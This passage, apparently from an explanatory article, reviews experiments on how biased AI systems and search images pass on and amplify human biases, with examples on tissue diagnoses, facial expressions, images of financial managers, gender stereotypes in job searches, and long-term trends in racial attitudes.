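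Vicente and Matute later tested a remedy in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026). They told some participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Although the two statements mean the same thing, stressing the errors made people less likely to follow bad advice and adopt the bias. A general warning also helped, unlike the warnings about biased autocomplete suggestions, possibly because people can check a diagnosis by looking at the cells again but have no such check for an opinion on the death penalty. People who had received a warning still made more errors than people who had worked without the AI.

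### How a small bias grows

An AI system can also learn a bias from people and amplify it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on those answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

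The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. Suppose 53% of the training answers are "sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts which ones. A classifier that answers "sad" 53% of the time at random will agree with the training answers in

0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 50.2% of cases

If a classifier is rewarded for accuracy and trained on random answers, 53% of which are "sad", it will match the most answers by always answering "sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained a classifier on such answers, it called every group of faces sad. When they used mostly correct answers with the same imbalance, the bias did not grow.

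Another 50 people then judged each group of faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the classifier's became more biased as they went on. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. People who saw other humans' answers instead of the classifier's showed no such change. Part of the difference came from the classifier's stronger bias and part from trust in machines, since people learned less of the bias when researchers told them the classifier was a person.

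Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop in which small errors grow. Their experiment ran this loop only once, from people to a classifier to other people. They didn't train a second classifier on the last group's answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off. In a separate task, estimating the movement of dots, an accurate algorithm improved people's estimates by about as much as a biased one distorted them. Participants underestimated the biased algorithm's influence on them.

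### Pictures of managers

Faces and dots have nothing to do with race, so Glickman and Sharot also tested images from Stable Diffusion. They asked the generator for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In an experiment with 100 people, participants repeatedly saw six photographs of real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of this task, some viewed the AI images, three at a time for a second and a half, while others viewed abstract patterns:

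| Share of choices that went to a white man | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed the AI images | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Viewed abstract patterns | 28.4% | 27.3% |

The AI images raised the share by about 7 percentage points compared with the patterns, with a margin of error from 1 to 13. The researchers replicated the result in a follow-up experiment. More than half of the increase came from a drop in the share for Asian women, and the shares for Black men and Black women fell by about one point each.

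This is the most direct evidence here that AI images can change a racial judgement, but participants only guessed who held a job, which is different from deciding who deserves it. They answered immediately after seeing dozens of pictures labelled as financial managers, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. Newer image generators also produce pictures of different people, so the result may not carry over to them.

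Experiments with internet searches go further on both points, but they concern gender. In *Propagation of Societal Gender Inequality by Internet Search Algorithms* (2022), Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio showed Americans image results for unfamiliar jobs, such as peruker (a wig maker). In one version about 90% of the people pictured were men, and in the other about half were. Participants had assumed that men did these jobs. Those who saw the mostly male results kept that belief, while the balanced results reversed it and made people more willing to hire a woman. Participants knew almost nothing about the jobs, which probably made their beliefs easier to change than beliefs about nurses or engineers.

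In *Online Images Amplify Gender Bias* (2024), Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues randomly assigned about 450 Americans to look up occupations in Google Images or Google News, or to search for unrelated things. People who had searched for images associated the occupations more strongly with one sex than people who had searched for text did, and a difference remained three days later. The experiment compared images with text, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a skewed algorithm. Ordinary photographs of a male-dominated job might have had the same effect.

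### Racial attitudes over time

The strongest evidence about race comes from decisions people made while they could see an AI system's recommendation. Most of the evidence that people keep a bias afterwards comes from experiments on tissue samples, facial expressions and gender. Researchers did not measure racial attitudes again after the first session in any of these experiments.

Other researchers have tracked racial attitudes over many years without measuring exposure to AI. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji (2022) analysed more than seven million tests taken by American visitors to a research website between 2007 and 2020. Implicit racial bias, measured by how quickly people paired racial groups with good and bad words, fell by about 26%, and the bias people openly reported fell by much more. The visitors were volunteers, so they don't represent the whole country, and the data end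 before image generators and chatbots became popular.

Image search was in wide use throughout those years. If its results harmed racial attitudes, the effect was too weak to stop the decline, although the decline might have been faster without it. Extending the series to 2026 would show whether the trend has changed since then, but not whether AI was responsible. To test that, researchers would have to randomly vary the pictures or recommendations people receive over several months and measure their racial attitudes before, during and after.
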